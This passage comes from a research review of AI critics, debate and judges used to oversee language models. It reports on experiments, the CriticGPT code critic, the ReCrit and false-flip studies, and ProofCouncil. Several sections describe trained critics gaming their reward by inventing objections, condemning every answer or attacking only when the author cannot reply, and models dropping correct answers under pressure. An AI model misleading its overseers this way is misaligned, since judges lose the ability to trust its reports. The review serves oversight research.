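The model could learn to recognise a wrong solution much more easily than it could learn to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Either problem would weaken the training signal under GRPO or a similar method. For example, if a judge gives a wrong solution seven votes out of eight whatever the critic writes, a valid objection and an empty one both receive a reward of 0.125, so the algorithm doesn't favour either. The experiment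 can't distinguish these explanations, and nobody examined the critiques from these runs in detail.

Progress with an honest reward was slow. The critic in the main debate game raised its reward more easily at first, but it could also win votes against right solutions, an option the honest critic lacked. The honest reward needs an answer key, so it could not replace the debate reward in philosophy.

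### An experiment in which the critic misled the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, which also trained on mathematics with an author, a critic and a weaker judge. In that experiment, the author became more accurate during training, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly as incomplete or inadequate, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version with two critiques and a rebuttal between them, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in its last message, when the author could no longer reply.

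The set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Google DeepMind | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the player's own starting model |
| Problems | hard for the player at first | mostly easy for the player at first |
| Private reasoning | long | at most 768 tokens |
| Critiques | at most 50 to 150 words | no comparable word limit |
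| Judge during training | stable for much longer than without a critic | rejected more and more right answers |

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. A critic that must object to every answer has a real flaw to report in only one case out of 20 when the author is right 95% of the time, compared with six out of 20 when the author is right 70% of the time. A critic on the easier problems therefore gets less practice at finding real flaws and more at inventing them. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the other player had largely mastered its problems, and they think this is why that team restricted the player's reasoning, which made the game less realistic.

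The length of the critiques is another likely cause, because Google DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed its judge when it had no word limit. If so, both experiments show that an unrestricted critic tends to exploit the judge, and the second team didn't restrict its critic enough. This doesn't explain why the author's accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's unrestricted runs but kept rising in the second team's experiment, perhaps because the second team's judge still rejected wrong solutions somewhat more often than right ones. The judge's capability may matter too, although the second team saw the same trend, more slowly, with the stronger of its two judges. Google DeepMind varied the word limit and the judge separately, and the second team varied the judge, but neither reported comparing easy and hard problems in an otherwise identical game, so it is uncertain how much the difficulty of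 the problems contributed.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics worked no better than having no critic, and concluded that training the critic along with the author was essential. A third team, working with ten coding problems, approximated training by having a model write up to 20 responses and keeping the one that won most often. Adding a critic made the author more accurate, but selecting the best critiques improved accuracy little further. Picking the best of 20 responses explores much less than reinforcement learning, and ten problems are too few to detect a modest benefit, so this is weak evidence against training critics.

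### Critics that could agree

The trained critics' habit of objecting could come from the reward or from the models themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a comparison, because its critics had no such training and could agree or disagree with the author. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both author and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the author's answer was correct.

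The judge always read the answer and the author's case for it. With a critic, it also read the critic's assessment. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the answer for itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

| Player and judge | Task | Gain with critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
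|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

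Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge often summarised the critique without checking it. The two conditions always occurred together, so we can't tell from five pairings which matters more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they rewrote in June 2026, adds a mathematics setting and describes the condition instead as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

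Where critics helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers that it rejected stayed about the same. When these critics made mistakes, they endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. The trained critics did the opposite. This comparison alone proves little because the models and tasks differ, but Google DeepMind's critic changed in the same direction within a single experiment, conceding often early in training and almost never later. Both results suggest that the reward is the main source of the invented objections.

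A critic that is free to agree also gives the judge information that a critic in the debate game does not. If it agrees with some answers and disagrees with others, the judge can do well by adopting its verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A fully trained debate critic labels nearly every answer wrong, so its verdict carries almost no information and the judge can learn only from its reasons. The gains Elasky and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to judges of trained critics.

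Later messages rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same after the full exchange of arguments as after the opening statements in 94% to 99% of cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found no benefit from rebuttals with their standard judge, which suggests that one critique is usually enough when the judge can check it.

### Flaws that no critic can point to

Even an honest, capable critic can lose if it detects that an argument is flawed but can't locate the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises when an author argues for a false claim in many steps, each of which looks plausible. The author may not be able to locate the flaw either, so the problem can arise without deliberate deception.

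A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, and that each has an independent 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the argument probably contains a flaw. But if the critic picks any one step and attacks it, the objection has only a 1% chance of being valid. A judge who requires the critic to identify the faulty step will accept almost every such argument, including the 63% that are flawed. A judge who rejects all long arguments on general suspicion will also reject the 37% that are sound.

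Google DeepMind's second critic prompt tells a critic that finds no error to direct the judge to the riskiest part of the solution. In one debate with the weaker judge, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at how the author had calculated and used a derivative. The author replied that the calculation was standard and correct, which it was, and the judge accepted the solution. The critic could have written the same message about a flawed solution, so the message directed the judge to a step to check but gave no evidence of an error.

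Competition mathematics partly avoids this difficulty, because a critic that can't find the error can still work out the answer and give it to the judge to check. Arguments in philosophy usually can't be checked this way. Focusing on final answers also has a drawback, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who has found a flaw may still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer is right. Pointing out a faulty step can therefore settle less than the theory of debate assumes.

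A word limit could make obfuscated arguments harder to answer, because showing that several individually plausible steps conflict may take far more than 150 words. None of these experiments measured how often a critic lost for this reason. Elasky and colleagues do not think the formal analysis of the problem applies directly to their set-up, and they cite theoretical work from 2025 on prover–estimator debate, a different game designed to make such arguments less rewarding.

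## What happens when invalid objections are rewarded, and how objections can be checked

By the end of its debate training, Google DeepMind's critic hardly ever admitted that a solution was correct, because objecting to a correct solution earned more reward than conceding. Developers could penalize rejected objections. The right penalty depends on how often invalid objections fool the judge.

### How large a penalty has to be

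The following reward is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment. A critic earns 1 if the judge accepts its objection, loses *c* if the judge rejects it, and gets 0 for saying that it found no flaw. If the position is sound, every objection is invalid. Let *b* be the probability that the judge accepts one anyway. The expected reward for objecting is then

*b* − (1 − *b*)*c*

which is above 0 whenever

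*c* < *b* / (1 − *b*)

For *b* = 0.3, the limit is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With any smaller penalty, the critic does best by objecting to every sound text. The limit rises quickly as the judge gets worse, from 0.11 at *b* = 0.1 to 1 at *b* = 0.5 and 4 at *b* = 0.8.

Under GRPO, even a large penalty for rejected objections may have no effect if it is introduced after the critic has stopped conceding. Suppose the critic objects in all four of its attempts, and the judge accepts two and rejects two. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the penalty *c* is 0 or 10. The size of the penalty matters only if the critic declines to object in at least one attempt in the group.

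A penalty that is too heavy causes the opposite error. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a valid objection, and *p* the critic's own estimate that a suspected flaw is real. Objecting pays if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the critic's best policy changes with the penalty as follows.

| Penalty | The critic should object if |
|---|---|
| 0.43 or less | it has any suspicion at all |
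| 1 | it is more than 33% sure |
| 4 | it is more than 83% sure |
| 9 or more | never |

When the penalty for a rejected objection is 4, a critic that is 80% sure of a flaw doesn't report it, although four in five such suspicions are right. When the penalty is 9, the critic doesn't report even the flaws it is certain of, because the judge wrongly rejects one in ten valid objections and each rejection cancels the reward from nine accepted ones.

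Useful penalties therefore lie between *b* / (1 − *b*) and *a* / (1 − *a*), or between 0.43 and 9 in this example. For a poor judge that accepts 60% of valid objections and 50% of invalid ones, the range narrows to 1–1.5. If the judge accepts both kinds equally often, no penalty can train the critic to tell them apart.

A developer can estimate *b* by giving the judge objections to texts known to be sound. If the judge accepts 30 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%, so the smallest useful penalty could be from 0.28 to 0.66. The estimate also goes out of date, because training favours whichever invalid objections the judge accepts most often, so *b* is likely to rise as the critic learns.

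### OpenAI's code critic

OpenAI faced a similar trade-off in 2024, when McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.

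Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the severe problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks (complaints too minor to matter), and its overall quality. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Training therefore penalized an invented bug only if the contractor noticed it.

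Planting bugs in code made critic training more likely to work. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors preferred the trained critic's reviews of planted bugs to human reviews more than 80% of the time. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred the model-written review 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the critic did, but they also invented far fewer bugs. Training lowered the critic's rate of invented bugs and nitpicks below ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate "quite high".

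Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug and also more likely to invent one. To control this trade-off, the team added a search when the critic was in use. The search forced the critic to quote further passages and comment on them, produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer, and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

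Here λ is the amount added to a critique's reward-model score for each objection it contains. Suppose one critique has two objections and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five objections and a score of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Users can therefore make the same critic more cautious or more thorough by changing λ, without retraining it.

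Without the search, the trained critic was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on bugs that human raters had already caught in ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic's caution and partly to the smaller amount of computing power behind it. They did not know which balance of precision and thoroughness would be best for training other models, because testing this would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

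Contractors also wrote reviews starting from the critic's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than the critic's own reviews. At the same level of thoroughness, contractors working with the critic made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone, whatever search setting it used.

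In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless. Most of this data was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic directed people to answers worth rechecking, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating. Some of the lower ratings may also reflect problems that the critic invented and the reviewer believed.

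### Precision first in everyday code review

OpenAI later decided that precision should come first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change to OpenAI's code. They accepted somewhat lower recall because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. In their formula, a comment is worth making if

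*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging gives

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A bug that would waste 180 minutes later is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than 15% sure of it, but for a bug that would waste 40 minutes, the reviewer should be more than 50% sure. Reporting a typo that would waste 5 minutes loses time even if the reviewer is certain. A penalty that treats all objections alike can't account for these differences.

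Unlike CriticGPT, the reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In a human evaluation on open-source projects, GPT-5 found many serious problems when it saw only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. A model trained for review and given the wider access made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Trębacz and colleagues found that reading the codebase and running code helped even before this training.

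In use, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the programmer to change the code. For changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote alone, the figure was 46%. These rates measure practical usefulness but not precision, because a programmer may ignore a valid comment or act on a false alarm, especially when another model helps with the change.

When training its coding models, OpenAI reverses the priorities and uses automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. These checks can use extra information about the task, so they rely less on guesses about what the programmer intended. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to pass such a check could become overcautious, and they advise against using one checker for both purposes.

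### Correct answers abandoned after a challenge

Programmers can ignore a bad comment, but a model that revises its own work may give up a correct answer because of one. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with science questions. A model answered a question and received a message that challenged the answer, asked the model to verify it, or expressed approval. The model then answered again. The messages contained no information about the right answer, so a challenge to a correct answer was an invalid objection with no reasons given.

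Qwen3-Max, the largest model in the test, answered 51.2% of the biomedical questions correctly before the message and 48.8% after it. It changed 4.7% of all its answers from wrong to right and 7.0% from right to wrong, which means it abandoned about one in seven of its initially correct answers. (The paper's introduction describes the 7.0% as a share of the correct answers, but its results table gives it as a share of all questions.) On the chemistry and earth science questions, it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

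The ReCrit method trains the answering model with a reward that depends on both answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 |
| right | right | 0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |
| right | wrong | −1 |

A reward based only on the final answer is the same for the first two rows, and the same for the last two. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, training with this reward led the model to correct 3.9% of all answers and change 3.7% from right to wrong, so the message had almost no net effect on accuracy. Rewarding the change between answers raised corrections to 7.5% and slightly reduced changes from right to wrong, to 3.3%.

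The complete method produced larger gains, but some of its models abandoned more correct answers than before. The table shows results for the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as percentages of all questions.

| Questions | Model | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | untrained | 53.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 53.0 |
| Chemistry | ReCrit | 50.5 | 16.5 | 6.0 | 61.0 |
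| Biomedicine | untrained | 25.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| Biomedicine | ReCrit | 24.4 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| Earth science | untrained | 39.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 37.6 |
| Earth science | ReCrit | 38.8 | 22.8 | 3.6 | 58.0 |

On the biomedical questions, the trained model corrected 24% of its wrong answers but gave up 29% of its right ones, compared with 5% before training. Its accuracy still rose overall because three quarters of its first answers were wrong. If those two rates stayed the same, the messages would lower the accuracy of any model whose first answers were right more than about 45% of the time.

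Part of the reported improvement comes from a separate step in which another model reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final one. For Qwen3.5-9B, adding this step raised the rate of corrections from 8.1% to 13.5% and the rate of spoiled answers from 1.7% to 4.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an extra attempt at the question.

### What makes a model give up a right answer

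In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested which part of a challenge causes what they call false flips, where a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Models read short scenarios and decided whether a claim about cause and effect was justified.

Their first measurement used only 20 correct answers per model. After the question "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed four of its 20 answers, GPT-4 Turbo changed one, and four other models changed none. With samples this small, four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and none out of 20 with a rate of up to 16%. For challenges that contained a critique, the same table reports rates of 0.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 8% for GPT-5.2. These rates cannot come from 20 cases, because each case would account for 5%.

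A later experiment varied the message and tested about 49 correct answers for each version. The table below gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, and its last column shows the calculated effect on the model's accuracy if it received the message after every answer, given that 87.5% of its first answers were right.

| Message to GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
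|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | +1.3 |
| Told it was wrong, no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | −16.6 |
| Told it was wrong, with the benchmark's own critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | +5.8 |
| Told it was wrong, with GPT-4o's causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o's causal critique only | 55.9% | 0% | +7.0 |
| GPT-4o's general critique only | 34.5% | 0% | +4.3 |

GPT-4o wrote its critiques from the scenario and the model's reasoning, without access to the right answer. In the causal version, it looked for problems such as a hidden common cause.

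Telling the model that its answer was wrong caused most of the harm. It also led the model to correct more of its real mistakes, but a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Critics in the debate game learned to claim that nearly every solution was wrong, which is the least helpful message in the table for such a model. A critique that gives its reasons and lets the model judge its own answer seems safer, although a result of 0 out of 49 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

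Chang and Geng found the same pattern for GPT-5.2, but that run is hard to trust. The model got 3.7% of the scenarios wrong in the first round of experiments and about 99% wrong in April, with the same prompt and scoring. They suspect that the model behind the service had changed. A 99% error rate on 1,360 scenarios would also leave only about 14 correct answers, but they report testing 49.

### Asking a second reader whether the flaw exists

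One way to protect both the judge and the author is to have a second model check each objection before it counts. In the earlier illustration, the judge accepted 30% of invalid objections. If the second model accepts 20% of them, and the two make mistakes independently, both accept 6%. The smallest useful penalty then falls from 0.43 to about 0.06. If the second model accepts every invalid objection that the judge accepts, the rate stays at 30% and the penalty at 0.43.

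The second reader also rejects some valid objections. If the judge and the second reader each independently accept 90% of valid objections, 81% pass both. Losing a valid objection matters more when it identifies a rare, serious flaw than when it is one of a list of small ones, so a developer might require a second reading only for minor complaints or for objections that would lead to a large change.

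Models are not automatically good at checking objections. GPT-5 mini assessed Wang and colleagues' labelled critiques much more accurately when it could compare them with human critiques. A second reader may therefore need reference material that the critic didn't have. A larger reasoning budget can also help. In Trębacz and colleagues' test, it mainly improved the reviewer's confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. The test included only problems that people had already identified, so it could not show whether any new findings were correct.

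People can also check objections, as the contractors who deleted CriticGPT's bad comments did. Those contractors could test code or consult a manual, but a person who reads an objection to an unfamiliar proof may have to trust the critic or repeat much of its work.

### Letting the author reply

A rebuttal takes little effort and can be used on any kind of text. The author can readily expose some false alarms, such as an invented quotation or an objection to a claim it never made. In Google DeepMind's debates, however, rebuttals helped only when the judge was weak and easily bluffed.

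The author also has to be willing to defend a right answer. GPT-4 Turbo gave up almost a third of its right answers when told they were wrong, and such an author would often accept a mistaken objection instead of rebutting it. Training an author to win debates removes this weakness but also leads it to defend wrong answers. A judge should therefore consider what a rebuttal shows about the objection and give little weight to whether the author concedes.

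### Tests and counterexamples

A critic can also support an objection with evidence that a program can check. If it claims that a function fails on an empty list, it can supply that input and the expected output, and running the function shows whether the actual output differs. The check can still mislead if the critic has misunderstood what the function is supposed to do, which is why Trębacz and colleagues count misread intentions among the causes of false alarms.

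*CriticAL* (2024) makes objections to statistical models checkable by requiring its critic to express each suspected mismatch between a model and the data as a summary statistic, a number that a program can calculate. In one demonstration, a regression model left out a relevant variable, the floor of a building. An ordinary language-model critic reported nonexistent problems, which led to a revision that added irrelevant variables such as county and soil. The critic required to use summary statistics prompted a targeted revision that added the floor.

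Tests of this kind are hard to obtain in large numbers. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, notes that programs with suitable tests are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems, and that writing tests by hand is impractical at scale. Automatically generated tests often cover too few cases, and for open-ended tasks it is hard to specify the correct behaviour.

Programs can check some objections to mathematical proofs, but not all. A program usually can't check an informal proof, but it can search for numbers or structures that violate one of the proof's intermediate claims. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but a failed search doesn't settle whether it is true. Even if a step is true, the objection that it is unproved may be right.

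Philosophical counterexamples can't be checked with the same certainty, because people can disagree about whether they are valid, as the raters in the Counterexample Game often did. Requiring a critic to name a specific case still helps, because the reader can then judge how that case should be classified instead of assessing a general complaint.

### A critic that has not seen the history

In long exchanges, a critic may also come to accept a flawed text after reading several revisions of it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics that guards against this. GPT-5.5 Pro serves as both author and critic. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, but the system resets its memory every three rounds. When a critic that remembers earlier rounds accepts a proof, a fresh critic that has seen none of the exchange must accept it too.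 The author can also question other language models or an agent that runs mathematical software.

The team entered the system in the second FirstProof challenge, which consisted of ten research problems without public solutions. Expert referees judged six of its proofs correct, with at most minor revisions. Technical errors kept the system from submitting anything for a seventh problem.

On the tenth problem, the critic with a memory accepted the proof seven times, and fresh critics rejected it each time. The referees later judged the proof incomplete. Without the fresh critics, the system would have stopped at the first acceptance with a flawed proof.

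Repetition makes such mistakes likely even for a fairly good critic. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts a flawed proof 10% of the time, and the author keeps revising without fixing the flaw. If each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 20 rounds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Seven fresh critics with the same error rate would have about a 52% chance of at least one of them wrongly accepting. Using a fresh critic therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it, so a system that allows many attempts should require more than one acceptance at the end.

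On the eighth problem, a critic accepted a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim the cited papers did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave this proof to GPT-5.5 Pro. With only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. When it was also given a human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after it was given the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. As with the labelled critiques, the model needed a reference to judge how serious the flaw was.

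On the third problem, the critic made the opposite error. It rejected the proof at every stage, but the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. The regular resets did not help, so a long memory was not the only cause. If the system had submitted only proofs that its critic accepted, it would have lost one of its six successes. Schmitt and colleagues also found that the author often got stuck trying to repair one issue without getting closer to a full solution, but they don't say how many of those issues were real.

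A fresh critic also shares some of the author's blind spots. On a separate set of open problems from researchers, the system twice solved an easier problem than the one the researcher had meant. Because the critic reads the problem the same way as the author, it is unlikely to notice this. The safeguards are also expensive. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem on FirstProof, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil completed. The fresh critic alone can't account for the extra successes, because the author also had help from other models and software.

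### Checking objections without an answer key

All four checks can run without an answer key, but they depend on different things.

| Check | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | mistakes that differ from the judge's | one objection misleads both |
| Rebuttal | an author that defends sound work and a judge that can follow the reply | the author gives way, or defends an error |
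| Test or counterexample | a claim precise enough to check | the test misstates what the position says |
| Fresh critic | independence from the earlier exchange | it repeats a false alarm, or misreads the task as the author did |

Tests and counterexamples have the best support because their results don't depend on another model's opinion. There is good evidence for using a fresh critic, but it comes from one problem, where the critic prevented a wrong acceptance. A fresh critic offers less protection against invalid objections. ProofCouncil's critics, for example, kept rejecting a correct proof. Rebuttals have mixed results, and the value of a second reader depends on its measured error rate.

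Philosophical objections often contain parts that a program can check. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the answer, and a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there. This check would have caught the made-up quotations that worked on Google DeepMind's weak judge. If a critic claims that a voting system elects the wrong candidate for a particular set of ballots, a program can count them. Neither check shows whether the critic has interpreted the text fairly or whether the case matters.

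The remaining questions have to be answered by a reader whose judgement has been tested by experts on similar objections. The failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument would pass any quotation check, since the premise about Bertie and Madeline does contain the word "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated the objection highly, so as a second reader it would also have accepted it.

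## Whether critique scores track the quality of reasoning

A developer who wants a second reader that rejects the failed Aunt Dahlia objection would naturally choose a model that reasons well in general. They might also hope that training a model on critique would improve its reasoning elsewhere. For both plans to work, better reasoners have to get better critique scores, and practice at critique has to carry over to other tasks. A critic also has to explain the flaws it detects, since an unexplained suspicion gives the author little to act on.

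### Better models and better ratings

Cooper and colleagues had reasons to doubt that stronger models would be better at rating philosophical critiques. Models learn from text that contains bad philosophy as well as good. Training a model to please its users can worsen its judgement, and safety training might make it less willing to question widely accepted ideas.

In 2025, they gave about 40 models a basic prompt without worked examples and compared the models' ratings with Emery Cooper's. The table shows some of the results on both measures, where lower is better.

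| Model | Ranking error | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 0.290 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better, and the order broadly matched general-purpose leaderboards. GPT-5's ranking error was less than half that of random ratings. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring slightly better than its successor, but most were within the margin of error of about ±0.02.

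How closely the results match a model's general ability also depends on the measure. GPT-5 nano, a very small model, was much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at ordering critiques but slightly better on the custom loss. Its scores may simply have been closer to the experts' typical score.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

All of these models are now out of date. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, covers newer ones and combines LMCA with two other benchmarks.

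| Part | Weight | What the model does | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | rates critiques | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | states probabilities and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | answers multiple-choice questions | about 100 |

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be conscious by 2040, and another copy gives a 40% chance that they will be conscious and have legal rights by then. The second outcome requires the first, so it can't be more likely. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and ACCoRD uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but consistent ones are weaker evidence in its favour. A model that gave both outcomes a 50% chance would satisfy this constraint even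 if it hadn't reasoned about either.

DTBench contains questions about decisions in which someone can accurately predict what the model will do, or in which the model interacts with a near copy of itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller, visible sum behind. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should take both, so the index leaves out 130 questions about the model's attitudes to such cases and includes 407 that have correct answers. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of these 407 right.

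The estimated ceiling for the whole index follows from the weights:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.1. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. General ability and the index therefore don't rank the leading models in exactly the same way, though some of the differences may be noise. (Fable 5 refused some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.)

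The total score doesn't show how good a model is at rating critiques. Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, which is worth about 97 points if the index rescales scores so that random guessing gets 0. Another model with 97 on DTBench could reach a total of 73.6 with either 60 on LMCA and 91 on ACCoRD or 70 on LMCA and 61 on ACCoRD. The LMCA score, which Epoch AI publishes separately, is therefore a better guide for choosing a judge.

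None of the three parts requires the model to write a critique. A model could be good at recognising strong objections but unable to think of them itself. It could also write one excellent objection among several bad ones and be unable to tell which is which.

### What a link with general ability can show

A rating score could rise with general ability for several reasons. Better models may follow philosophical arguments more accurately, but they may also know more of the published objections or be better at applying a rubric several pages long. They might even be better at recognising model-written critiques, which helps because those in LMCA are mostly weak.

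Some invented numbers show why a high correlation isn't enough. Suppose that LMCA scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and that the quality of the critiques a model writes also has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Even if rating and writing have nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

A researcher can remove the shared part by calculating a partial correlation. If *r*ᵣᵥ is the correlation between rating and writing, and *r*ᵣ and *r*ᵥ are their correlations with general ability, the partial correlation is

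(*r*ᵣᵥ − *r*ᵣ*r*ᵥ) / √((1 − *r*ᵣ²)(1 − *r*ᵥ²))

This is 0 if the correlation between rating and writing is 0.81, and about 0.47 if it is 0.9. In the first case, a developer would learn nothing more about a model's critiques from its LMCA score than from a general leaderboard. Calculating this for real models would require expert ratings of critiques that each model wrote, and the index doesn't include any.

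### Whether models can explain the flaws they detect

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this in 2022 by comparing three skills on the same scale. They used models of five sizes, and trained each one to write answers, judge them and criticise them, so that the critic would know whatever the author knew. They then measured the quality of the answers that resulted from each skill:

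- **Generating:** the model writes an answer.
- **Discriminating:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it thinks is less likely to have flaws.
- **Critiquing:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person or program checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid objection wins.

Suppose one of two summaries gets a story's setting wrong. If the model suspects this summary, it will select the other one when asked to discriminate between them. But if its critique only complains about the writing style, a person relying on the critique will see no serious flaw in either summary and will choose no better than chance. The difference between the two results measures how much of the model's judgement its critique did not convey.

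One of the quality measures was how often people preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one. If the ordinary answer is one of the two candidates, a perfect selector scores 75%. Half the time it picks the other candidate because it is better, which counts as a win. The rest of the time it keeps the ordinary answer, which is a tie and counts as half a win. A useless selector scores 50%, so the results fall in a fairly narrow range.

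Both selection methods improved the answers, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Which method worked better depended on the task.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | a shortcoming of the summary | discriminating |
| Making a logical formula true (3-SAT) | a part of the formula that is still false | discriminating |
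| Adding two six-digit numbers | a wrong digit and its correct value | critiquing |
| Reading-comprehension questions | a wrong answer and the right one | critiquing |

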